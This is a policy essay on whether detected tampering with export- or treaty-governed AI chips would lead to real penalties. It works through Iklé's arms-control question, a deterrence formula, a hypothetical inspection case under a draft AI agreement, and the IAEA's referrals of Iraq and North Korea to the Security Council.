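# Whether detected tampering with governed AI chips would bring real consequences

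## Why catching a violator is not enough to deter one

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors that do the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run large AI systems. A handful of companies control their production. Nvidia leads in design, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates the chips, and ASML of the Netherlands supplies machines essential to the fabrication plants. Developers of the most capable systems use enormous numbers of chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one developer that uses more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for training.

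Chips are a convenient point at which to regulate AI because each one is a physical object that sits in one place and that somebody had to sell, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them across a border in seconds. High-end data-centre AI chips also made up less than 0.00025% of the world's chip output as of 2023, according to a figure cited by O'Gara and colleagues, so regulators can write rules for them that don't affect phones, cars or ordinary servers.

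A governed chip is an AI accelerator whose location or use is subject to rules. On-chip safeguards, inspectors or both check that the owner follows them. An on-chip safeguard is a hardware or firmware feature that reports on the chip or restricts it. For a location check, the chip uses a secret key to sign replies to servers at known places around the world, and the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. Other designs would cap the number of chips that can be linked into one training cluster, or would make a chip depend on an operating licence, a cryptographic permission that expires unless someone renews it.

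Tampering means breaking the rules by altering, bypassing or removing a chip's safeguards. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify the secret key as the main weakness of location checks. An owner who extracts the key can have another machine answer from the permitted address while the chip works elsewhere. A tamper-proof chip would fail or destroy itself when someone interfered with it, while a tamper-evident chip carries a trace that an inspector can find afterwards.

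Nobody has yet shown how to make AI chips tamper-proof against a state with good laboratories and plenty of time, and O'Gara and colleagues list this as an open problem. Scher and Thiergart, who assume that the adversary is a well-resourced state, expected the great majority of the verification methods they surveyed to need years of research and development before use. As a stopgap, they suggest having inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras. But inspectors may find tampering too late to prevent it. Inspections then restrain the owner only so far as the owner fears the consequences of discovery, and Scher and Thiergart deliberately left enforcement out of their study.

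### Whose rule, and who breaks it

The consequences of a detected violation depend first on where the rule comes from. It may be a condition of export, where a government lets its companies sell chips abroad only if the chips report their location, as members of the US Congress have proposed in the Chip Security Act. That government can take its own exporters to court, but against a foreign buyer it can mainly refuse further shipments. The rule may instead be domestic, such as a duty to report large training runs, which the government can enforce with its own inspectors, judges and police. Or it may come from an international agreement in which states promise each other to limit what they do with their chips, as in the draft AI agreements that researchers have written. No police force has authority over these states, so they must punish one another or persuade an international body to do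 it.

Deterrence depends just as much on who the offender is. A smuggler wants a resale profit and risks prison and the loss of the goods if caught where a willing prosecutor can act. Elsewhere, the smuggler can close one front company and open another. A government can threaten an established company's revenue, its suppliers and its executives who travel. A state can refuse entry to inspectors, shelter its companies and smugglers, and retaliate against whoever punishes it.

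How hard a violation is to punish depends on both the offender and the setting. If a trader in the exporting country diverts a crate of chips, customs officers can deal with it. If a foreign defence ministry buys the same crate and strips out the safeguards, it breaks the same rule, but customs officers can do nothing about it. The hardest case is a state that breaks an agreement with other states, which is also the subject of the oldest literature on punishment after detection.

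### Iklé's question

Around 1960, the American debate about a nuclear test ban focused on how to detect secret tests. Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute with close ties to the military, thought it should also cover what happens after detection. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a potential violator unless the violator fears that unfavourable consequences will outweigh the gains. Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made the argument to a wider public in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, under the title "After Detection—What?" He meant the question seriously and went through the possible answers. The most useful guide to the article is *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (2001), in which Roberts points out that both supporters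 and opponents of arms control tend to remember the question as rhetorical.

Iklé thought world opinion was the weakest of the four kinds of consequence he considered, because the public forgets quickly and its anger seldom leads to political or military changes that hurt the violator.

Iklé saw some use in economic and political sanctions by the injured country, chiefly against cautious violators, but he doubted that governments would keep them up. By the time anyone detects the evasion, it is an accomplished fact, and the injured government usually has other business with the violator that looks more promising than a long quarrel. He also thought such sanctions would achieve little without military measures behind them.

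Some military measures merely restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement. If one side tests in secret, the other resumes testing; if one side unlocks its chips, the other lifts its own limits. Iklé thought this a poor deterrent, and Roberts quotes his summary of the cheat's reasoning: "heads you lose, tails we're even". A violator who escapes notice comes out ahead, and one who is found out lands roughly where it would have been had nobody signed anything. (It does lose whatever the agreement was worth to it, which for some parties is a good deal.)

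The remaining measures go beyond restoration. The injured country treats the violation as evidence of hostile intent, gives up on negotiated restraint and arms itself until the violator is worse off than before. Iklé expected this prospect to deter best, because a state tempted by a short-term gain would have to weigh it against a long-term reversal. But the punisher would also have to spend more on defence and accept a greater risk of open military competition, and a violator can foresee this. Iklé warned that a state will cheat even under excellent inspection if it believes it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

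Forty years later Roberts asked whether this pessimism still held. Some changes had made punishment easier. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with standing bodies to hear complaints; multilateral sanctions had become more usable; and the major treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons now named the UN Security Council as the last resort. Other changes had made punishment harder. Most members of a large treaty are in no danger from any particular cheat, and Roberts observed that Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's violations, while East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's. Many US allies had also stopped taking American accusations on trust after the Reagan administration failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast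 Asia.

Roberts concluded that the context had changed fundamentally but the problem had hardly changed. Apart from cases where the violator's regime changed, as in Russia, he found few in which anyone had brought a violator back into compliance. This is strong evidence about restoring compliance but weaker evidence about deterrence, because Roberts studied governments that had already cheated and could not count those that considered cheating but were deterred.

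### The arithmetic

Iklé's argument fits into one inequality. Let G be what the tamperer gains, d the chance that somebody detects the tampering, r the chance that a penalty follows detection, and L the loss that the penalty inflicts. A tamperer who keeps the gain either way can expect to come out ahead by G − (d × r × L). Deterrence therefore needs

d × r × L > G

Suppose that unlocking a cluster of chips is worth 100 units to its owner. Inspectors catch four tamperers in five, a penalty follows one detection in four, and the penalty is 300 units, three times the gain. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.25 × 300 = 60 units, which is less than the gain of 100, so the owner tampers.

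| Case | d | r | L | Expected loss | More than the gain of 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.25 | 300 | 60 | No |
| Perfect detection | 1.0 | 0.25 | 300 | 75 | No |
| Penalty twice as likely | 0.8 | 0.5 | 300 | 120 | Yes |
| Penalty twice as heavy but less likely | 0.8 | 0.1 | 600 | 48 | No |

Perfect detection raises the expected loss only to 75, and because d cannot exceed 1, no improvement in sensors, seals or inspections can close the remaining gap. Doubling r, the chance of a penalty, raises the expected loss to 120, which is more than enough, since the break-even r is about 0.42. A 10% improvement in any factor raises the expected loss by 10%, but some factors have more room to improve than others. Money should go into detection where detection is poor and punishment is nearly automatic, as with a domestic rule in a well-policed country. Better inspection adds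 little deterrence when inspectors already find most tampering and governments seldom act on it.

The last row of the table shows why threatening a severe penalty may not help. A heavier penalty usually does more harm to the punisher too, so the punisher is less likely to impose it. In this row, the penalty is twice the original size but deters less. Iklé's strongest measures have the same problem.

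All three quantities on the left are also the tamperer's own estimates, so a plan to punish raises r only if the tamperer knows about it, and only to the extent that the tamperer believes it.

### Managing or punishing

Everything so far assumes a violator who weighs gains against losses. An influential school of international lawyers and political scientists denies that most violations result from such a calculation. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) presume that states mostly mean to keep their agreements. They acknowledge that this can only be a presumption, since nobody could devise a statistical test of how often states comply in general, but they offer reasons for it. Reweighing gains and losses at every turn takes time and effort, so bureaucracies follow the rule they have. States agree only to treaties that suit them, and the long bargaining beforehand, at home and abroad,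 shapes what they see as their interests. Officials also feel some obligation to obey a rule because it is a rule.

On this view, breaches usually result from ambiguous treaty language, states' lack of capacity to do what they promised, or social or economic changes beyond a government's control. This list comes from *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), the main reply to the school. The school's members think it is pointless to punish any of these, and would instead settle the dispute over meaning, send money or technicians, and make everyone's conduct more visible. Chayes and Chayes add that governments seldom use sanctions because they are costly, hard to mobilise and of doubtful effect.

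Governed chips could break the rules without anyone intending to cheat. A data centre might replace a failed board and lose the seal attached to it. A firmware update might break the location check on ten thousand chips at once. An operator in a poor country might be unable to afford the monitoring equipment. An inspector who treated each of these as an attack would soon lose operators' cooperation.

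Chayes and Chayes also make a bolder claim, which Downs and colleagues quote, that a high probability of discovery can deter by itself, regardless of the prospect of sanctions, because discovery reduces the benefit of cheating. If discovery alone destroyed half of the gain in the formula, then with d at 0.8 the expected gain would fall from 100 to 60, equal to the expected loss in the first row of the table. So the claim holds wherever an advantage depends on secrecy or the other side can quickly offset it. It looks doubtful for tampering that went undetected long enough to train a model, because the owner can copy the finished model and keep using it after inspectors have found the opened chips.

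Downs and colleagues reply that states choose their treaties. If governments avoid agreements that they could not enforce, the agreements that exist will show high compliance and little punishment, but that record does not show what would happen under a more demanding agreement. They compare this to a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%, counts equally few mistakes in both, and concludes that rehearsals do nothing. She has overlooked that the orchestras that rehearsed less chose easier music.

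In their terms, an agreement is hard because of its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. Their example is two countries that start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. Each punishes cheating by going back to high tariffs for a time. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a cut of 5%, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The penalty need not be of the same kind as the offence or seem fair, so long as the violator loses at least as much as it gained. Punishment is certain in the tariff model, but with the starting values of d and r in the table, the penalty would have to exceed five times the gain.

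Their historical evidence points the same way but does not settle the matter. The SALT II agreement of 1979 between the United States and the Soviet Union looked strict, yet it let each side's nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. World trade rules acquired quicker and more automatic penalties as they became more demanding. The Washington Naval Treaty was the most ambitious arms control agreement of the interwar years and had the most violations. Vague drafting can hardly explain why a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20%. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding to many of those it knew about, so both d and r were low. Downs and colleagues admit that the treaties that cut nuclear and conventional forces around the end of the Cold War count against their argument, because those treaties made deep cuts without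 enforcement provisions. But they argue that the cuts may be less deep than they look, since the baseline is the behaviour of a Soviet system that was disappearing.

The two camps are closer than their labels suggest. Chayes and Chayes expected that if the Soviet Union had built a missile defence in breach of the 1972 treaty against such systems, the United States would have reacted with far more hostility, across the board, than if no treaty had existed, which amounts to a large L without a penalty clause. Downs and colleagues suspect that the most effective punishment comes from individual states acting on their own. The camps disagree mainly about how strong the temptation to cheat is, and for governed chips that varies with the rule. A duty to declare chips that a government never meant to hide is shallow, and consultation and technical help should deal with most lapses. A cap on training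 runs that a leading AI power would otherwise exceed is about as deep as an agreement can be. Operators also don't extract a secret key from a sealed processor through misunderstanding, so where inspectors can show that it happened, there is already a strong case that the breach was deliberate.

A tamperer who is caught might face any of the following:

- referral to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or force unless one of its five permanent members uses its veto;
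- armed attack on the data centre or the plants that supply it;
- an answer in kind, in which the injured party withholds its own obligations, for instance by lifting the same limits on its own chips;
- the end of the agreement, with everything that the offender gained from it;
- remote disabling, by a command to the chips or a refusal to renew their operating licences;
- supply denial, meaning no more chips, parts, manufacturing equipment, servicing or cloud access;
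- penalties on companies and the people who run them, from fines and prison to a US denial order, which bars a named firm from receiving goods subject to US export rules;
- economic sanctions on trade, banks or assets outside the chip industry.

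## How a tampering alarm would become a decision to punish

Before a tamperer suffers any of these penalties, officials have to establish what happened, decide who is to blame and agree on a response. A case can stall at any step. If there were five steps and a case had an 80% chance of getting through each, about 33% of detected violations would end in a penalty. That is less than the roughly 42% needed for deterrence in the earlier worked example.

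Suppose a private company owns a data centre with 20,000 H100 chips and rents them out. The host country has joined an agreement that limits AI training. On a routine visit, inspectors find broken seals on 300 of the chips.

No such agreement is in force, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the full text of one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and confines any cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to declared and monitored sites. For disputes, they borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose *Article IX* covers questions and inspections and whose *Article XII* covers penalties.

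The procedure has to be quick. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned amount of training, but 300 at the same efficiency would need about 39 days. The tamperer may also have started training well before anyone noticed the broken seals.

### Questions, inspections and a pause

Under Article XI of the draft, a government worried about the seals first notifies the accused government, the head of the agreement's technical body and the Executive Council, which governs the agreement. The accused government must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, which Scher and colleagues thought too long for digital technology.

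The accused government might answer that a contractor removed the seals to repair the cooling system, and this might be true. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists five escalating responses to evidence that doesn't settle whether anyone cheated: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive verification, a temporary pause and a partial penalty.

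A government that wants to stall can send a prompt but uninformative answer. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accuser can then ask again, call for a group of experts to examine the evidence and request a special session of that treaty's Executive Council. If 60 days pass without a resolution, or sooner if it considers the matter urgent, it can request a special session of the Conference of all member states. The 300 chips could finish a banned training run three weeks before those 60 days end. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, or as a violation in its own right. This works against open refusal, but less well against a government that keeps sending uninformative answers.

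If the answer doesn't satisfy the inspectors, they can concentrate on the suspicious site, for example by checking the other 19,700 chips, interviewing the contractor and sampling the site's records more often. Baker and colleagues compare this to how the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities. When the agency's findings are unclear, it often recounts a facility's whole stock of nuclear material. Such a recount is slow and expensive, which gives operators a reason to look after their seals.

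The draft gives inspectors continuous access to declared sites. To enter an undeclared building, for instance because some of the 300 chips have gone missing, they need a challenge inspection, for which the accused government must grant access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must first approve the inspection by consensus, and both the accuser and the accused must accept the inspectors.

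Scher and colleagues modelled the inspections in their draft on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they let one objection in the Council prevent an inspection. Under the Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote.

Inspectors may still not know what the 300 chips were doing. To protect trade secrets, an automated compliance test might reveal only whether a workload passed or failed. Baker and colleagues would relax this protection in stages. The tests would release more detail, more people would examine the operator's declarations, and eventually inspectors might read the operator's code. An honest company has good reasons to resist such disclosure, so its refusal is weaker evidence of a violation than a refusal to let inspectors into the building.

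In extreme cases, the inspectors could demand that some or all of the operator's clusters be switched off during the investigation. The draft requires an operator to power off its chips whenever the technical body cannot be sure enough how they are being used, and inspectors then check that the chips stay off. Any member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decision.

Of these early responses, only a pause stops the training, though it doesn't affect clusters that inspectors haven't found. Baker and colleagues warn of a high economic cost, but the cost depends on how many chips stop. At $2 per chip per hour, a rental price they use in another calculation, a week's pause costs about $100,000 for the 300 chips and $6.7 million for the whole site. An agreement could reasonably make a pause of the 300 chips automatic.

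### The company or its government

Somebody also has to decide whom to blame. A customer might have bribed a technician to break the seals, the company might have broken them to sell unmonitored computing, or the government might have ordered it. Baker and colleagues would use reporting duties to tell these cases apart. The company and the government are closer to the chips than any international inspector, so they should notice tampering sooner. If the company reports its customer, suspicion falls on the customer; otherwise it falls on the company. The same reasoning applies to whether a government reports a company on its territory.

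This test can mislead, because careless companies keep quiet as well as guilty ones, and a government that ordered the tampering can denounce the company as soon as it hears that inspectors are coming. A report is therefore weak evidence unless it was made before the alarm.

Testimony may help more, at least where the tampering took skill. Few people can extract a secret key from a chip, for example, though almost anyone can break a seal. A hardware security academic told Baker's team that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 researchers in the field, including graduate students. The team thinks inspectors could identify most of the leading researchers and give them a chance to speak up.

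Under the draft, each government promises to keep everyone in its jurisdiction within the training limits. If the 300 chips ran a banned training job, the government has broken the agreement even if the company acted alone. But the penalty still depends partly on who is blamed. A government that blames a company can prosecute it at home and ask other states to drop the matter. Those states may be glad to agree because, as Iklé pointed out, they usually have other business with the violator.

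Inspectors also need authority to name a culprit, which Article XI of the draft doesn't mention. The experience of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, shows why it should. Whether OPCW investigators identify those responsible depends on the type of investigation, according to the International Peace Institute (2017). Under Article IX of the convention, they investigate whether a member state has used a chemical weapon, but under Article X they need not identify anyone. The OPCW's fact-finding mission in Syria had no mandate to do so. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes how chemical attacks in Syria and in Salisbury, England, polarised the OPCW's governing bodies, and members came to dispute whether investigations that assign blame were wise or even legal. An AI agreement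 could avoid this dispute by settling the inspectors' mandate before the first accusation.

### The finding, the vote and the penalty

Under the draft, the Executive Council determines whether a violation took place. The technical body can compile documents for the Council, hold closed sessions with experts and recommend a solution. The accused government has five days to reply, but Article XI sets no deadline for the Council's decision, so the Council can deliberate until long after the 39 days have passed.

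The Council's initial members are the United States and China. It takes what the draft calls "proactive" decisions by consensus, and a finding of violation presumably counts as one. Neither Article III, which sets up the Council, nor Article XI excludes an accused member from the decision. If the data centre is in the United States or China, the accused government can therefore block the finding. If it is in a third country, both members must agree, so either can block a finding against a friendly country. The draft allows the Council to admit more members, each of which could also block findings.

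Chemical weapons negotiators handled this differently. OPCW technical staff establish the facts and leave the judgement to the member states. Trapp, who advised on the negotiations, finds the treaty vague about who makes that judgement. Some negotiators insisted that each state should decide for itself, while others expected the Executive Council to decide. Trapp infers from the voting rules that the Council can make the judgement. It decides by two thirds of all its members, so no single state can block a finding, but just over a third of the members can.

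If the AI agreement's Council finds a violation, it can require the offender to accept extra monitoring or new restrictions, or to give up hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend that members take protective action, which may include military strikes. The Council has the most power over the mildest measures, because the offender may comply with an order to accept more cameras or hand over chips, but sanctions happen only if other governments choose to impose them.

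The severity of surrendering hardware depends on how many chips are lost. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so the 300 chips are worth about $9 million. Losing them would hurt a small company but would hardly trouble a government that wanted the model. Confiscating all 20,000 chips would be a more serious penalty, costing the owner about $625 million, but it would also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong.

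The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an offender more chances to correct a breach. Its Executive Council first asks the state to fix the problem by a set date. If the state does not, the Conference can suspend its rights and privileges under the treaty on the Council's recommendation. Where a breach may seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the Conference can recommend collective measures, which do not include force. It must bring especially grave cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Article XII gives these powers to the Conference, although Scher and colleagues' commentary attributes them to the Council. The Conference seeks consensus but, if that fails, can decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting after a cooling-off period.

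Trapp judges that this system worked well for years. When states fell short of their obligations, the OPCW asked informally for clarification, sent technical help or set targets for a return to compliance. The system broke down over the use of chemical weapons in Syria. Its success in minor cases is roughly what Chayes and Chayes would expect, and its failure in the serious one is roughly what Downs and colleagues would expect. For the 300 chips, this record suggests that the procedure would deal well enough with a careless contractor but poorly with a government that had ordered the tampering.

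Many cases would probably end with strong suspicion but no finding. A patient violator could exploit this by tampering with 300 chips at each of ten sites and preparing a plausible excuse for each site. For such cases, Baker and colleagues suggest a partial penalty, or a full penalty applied only with some probability, so that a series of ambiguous breaches does not add up to an unpunished violation. The arithmetic is sound, but governments would sometimes have to punish an innocent party, and they would have to do so outside a Council that requires consensus.

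### What governments have agreed

Researchers have worked out the inspections in far more detail than the penalties. Scher and Thiergart left enforcement out. Baker and colleagues cover responses to a serious proven violation in one row of a table, which lists options such as matching the violation, sanctions, export controls and attacks on the offender's facilities. They hope these measures will deter violations well enough that nobody has to use them, because the measures would also hurt the states that imposed them.

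In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide an international AI agreement into rules, institutions that settle disputes and penalise violations, and technical mechanisms. They examine only the mechanisms and compare eight other proposals, leaving out those about institutional design. By enforcement they mostly mean physical control over chips. They regard complete shutdown as a reliable last resort because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one point. In the broken-seals case, however, the operator is one of the suspects, so the inspectors would need to control the switch themselves or rely on the host government to do so.

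Governments have agreed on much less than the researchers have drafted. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a US–China dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, with the next meeting due by November. It also announced a channel for discussing AI incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The terms he reported include no chip limits, verification or penalties.

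The two presidents met again in China in November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said afterwards they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. This promise concerns military command rather than chips, and according to the US broadcaster VOA, no written statement from the talks contains it. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen during the same trip, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

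An American official who suspected tampering in a Chinese data centre could perhaps ask about it through the incident channel, which would match the opening step of Article XI. But neither the dialogue nor the channel gives inspectors a right to enter the building, and China has not promised in either to limit what its chips do. The United States licenses the sale of some advanced chips to China, so it could still act under its own export rules, but it would be enforcing a condition of sale rather than an agreement between the two countries.

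## Iraq, North Korea and referral to the UN Security Council

The Chemical Weapons Convention refers its gravest cases to the UN Security Council, and an agreement on AI chips could do the same. Nuclear inspectors have the most experience with such referrals, so their record gives some idea of the consequences a tamperer might face.

These inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments set up in 1957. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons. Each of the others must have a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, under which it declares its nuclear material and the agency checks that none of it goes into bombs.

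### The route from an inspector to the Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the 35-government Board of Governors. If the Board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it must call on the state to fix the violation at once. It must also report the case to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. If the state still does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of equipment and materials. The General Conference, which includes all members, can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote.

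A finding needs only a simple majority of the governors voting, so no single government can block it, whereas either the United States or China could block one under the draft AI agreement. But the Board's own penalties mostly consist of taking back help that the state had received. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, notes in *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), that the Agency has neither the authority nor the means to stop a diversion physically. Its main tool is reporting the case to the Security Council.

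The Board also has more choice about that report than the statute suggests. Under the statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance, but under the standard safeguards agreement it only "may" report when the Agency cannot verify that material has stayed in peaceful use. Heinonen concludes that in practice the Board decides whether to report. For example, the Board found Iran non-compliant in June 2025 but did not vote to report it to the Council until September 2026, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

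The Council also has discretion. It decides for itself whether a case threatens international peace, and a substantive resolution needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto.

The IAEA's examples of non-compliance include interfering with safeguards equipment and obstructing inspectors, as well as diverting nuclear material. A similar rule would suit an agreement on governed chips. Deliberately breaking a seal would then be a violation whatever the chips had computed, and inspectors could establish it without reconstructing the workload or reading the operator's code.

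### Iraq

Iraq belonged to the NPT, accepted ordinary inspections and had a seat on the IAEA's Board in 1991. The IAEA discovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme only after the country had lost a war.

In August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, and within days the Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq. A coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out in early 1991. On 3 April the Council adopted resolution 687, which ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and let inspectors destroy whatever they found, and kept the trade embargo in place in the meantime.

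Iraq submitted a declaration that April. Inspections in May and June raised so many questions that it had to submit another. On 18 July the Board found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement, the first such finding in the Agency's history. Thirty-one governments voted in favour, Cuba, Nigeria and Tunisia abstained, and only Iraq voted against. In August the Security Council adopted resolution 707, which condemned the breach and demanded full disclosure.

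The inspectors who enforced these resolutions had far greater powers than under ordinary safeguards. They could search for undeclared sites, and they destroyed equipment as well as counting it. They also helped build a system to give warning of exports to Iraq that had both civilian and weapons uses. In December 1998, after Iraq stopped cooperating, the inspectors left and the United States and Britain bombed the country. For almost four years the IAEA could only analyse data from a distance. Its inspectors returned in November 2002 and left in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion.

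The governments that invaded Iraq said it still had forbidden weapons programmes. The Iraq Survey Group, the specialists they sent to search the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that they had found no concerted effort to restart it. The group also concluded that he had wanted to recover the ability to make forbidden weapons once sanctions ended.

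The Iraq case is weak evidence that referral leads to punishment. The embargo began about 11 months before the Board's finding, in response to the invasion of Kuwait, and the order to disarm came three and a half months before the finding. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, observes that the Council seems to have assumed from intelligence reports that Iraq was violating the NPT. The Council also gave the nuclear inspections to the Director General, Hans Blix, rather than to the Agency, to keep the Board from interfering. The Board's report therefore gave the Council little new information. All five veto holders had co-sponsored the Board's resolution, and Iraq had just attacked its neighbour and lost. A government considering chip tampering, but not an invasion, can't infer much from this case about its own chances of being punished.

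The Iraq case is better evidence of what a determined Council can do once it has decided to punish. For 12 years, inspections, sanctions and the fear of further attack kept Iraq from rebuilding a programme that its leader still wanted. This was a success for a violator of that size.

The embargo lasted just as long, and civilians bore most of the harm. Iraq could not sell oil legally until late 1996, when supervised sales began to pay for food and medicine, and by then much of the population had fallen into poverty. The number of deaths remains disputed. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, estimated in 1999 that about 500,000 fewer children under five would have died between 1991 and 1998 if child mortality had kept falling as it had in the 1980s. Surveys after 2003 found no comparable rise in child deaths, and the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli argued in 2017 that the Iraqi government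 had rigged the earlier data. War damage and the government's own decisions added to the hardship the sanctions caused.

Iraq's rulers had given up their nuclear programme but continued to obstruct the inspectors who might have confirmed this, and they were punished much as if the programme still existed. The formula for deterrence assumes that a state which complies suffers no loss. If compliance doesn't end the penalty, the state has less reason to comply. A government accused of hiding AI chips would face the same difficulty, because it can show inspectors the chips it has but can't easily prove that it has no others.

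### North Korea

North Korea is a better test than Iraq, because it had not recently invaded another country or lost a war when the IAEA Board reported it to the Security Council. It joined the NPT in 1985 and had 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but took more than six years. In May 1992 it declared its nuclear material, including a little plutonium. IAEA laboratories analysed samples of the plutonium and found that its history did not match the declaration. North Korea had apparently separated plutonium from reactor fuel at least once more than it admitted.

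The IAEA gave North Korea many chances to explain. Blix at first asked only for "visits" to two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that he suspected of holding undeclared waste. When those requests failed, he asked for a special inspection, and North Korea refused. At a closed meeting in February 1993, the United States showed the Board satellite photographs of a trench running from a laboratory to an underground waste tank. According to Findlay, no government had shared intelligence with the Board before. The North Korean ambassador called the pictures fake, but the Board unanimously declared the inspection "essential and urgent". In March, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT.

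On 1 April 1993 the Board found North Korea non-compliant by 28 votes to two, with four abstentions. Inspectors had caught the violation and governments had formally condemned it within a year of the safeguards agreement taking effect. But one of the two votes against came from China, which has a veto in the Security Council. (The other was Libya's.)

The Council first issued a statement of concern. After a month of argument, it adopted resolution 825 on 11 May. Because of Chinese opposition, the resolution only "called upon" North Korea to comply. It contained no sanctions. The resolution came 40 days after the Board's finding, by which time the 300 chips with broken seals in the earlier example would have finished their banned training run, which needed about 39 days.

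North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT in June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect. The next spring it removed the fuel from its Yongbyon reactor without letting inspectors make their usual checks, which kept them from reconstructing how much plutonium the reactor had produced. In June 1994 the IAEA Board imposed one of the few penalties within its own power, suspending all technical assistance except medical aid. North Korea left the IAEA three days later.

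The United States then negotiated the Agreed Framework of October 1994, under which North Korea froze its main plutonium facilities and promised to return to full compliance. In exchange, it would receive fuel oil, better relations with the United States and nuclear power reactors less suited to making bombs. The deal helped, because IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze for about eight years. But they never resolved the original discrepancy, and other governments would have seen a violator being offered new reactors.

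The arrangement collapsed after October 2002, when the United States confronted North Korea with evidence of a secret uranium enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors and declared its withdrawal from the NPT effective in January 2003. The Board reported North Korea to the Council again in February, but the members again could not agree on a response.

North Korea tested a nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council adopted resolution 1718, which imposed the first mandatory sanctions on the country, thirteen and a half years after the Board's finding.

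A delay of that length weakens a penalty even when the penalty is certain. In the earlier example, the tamperer gained 100 units by unlocking a cluster and lost 300 if punished. If the tamperer discounts future losses by 10% a year, a loss of 300 units that arrives after 13.5 years counts as only about 83 today. That is less than the 100 gained, so tampering would be worthwhile even if detection and eventual punishment were both guaranteed. North Korea already had the bomb when the sanctions arrived, so they also came too late to prevent what they were meant to punish.

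### Sanctions without a monitor

The Council passed nine more sanctions resolutions between 2009 and 2017. It relied on a Panel of Experts to investigate violations and report twice a year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate, and the panel shut down on 30 April.

The sanctions remain in force, since lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. But Russia, a veto holder that once voted for the sanctions, has made them harder to enforce. In October 2024, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, formed a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to take over the panel's work. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) describes it as a voluntary group. Neither Russia nor China belongs to it, so it has to investigate evasion without help from North Korea's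 two most powerful neighbours.

Enforcement of UN sanctions on North Korea was weak in 2026. The *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, indicated that the Council still had not appointed a chair for its North Korea sanctions committee. The US government accused North Korea of stealing more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency during 2025, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). Such income helps North Korea offset the losses that sanctions still cause.

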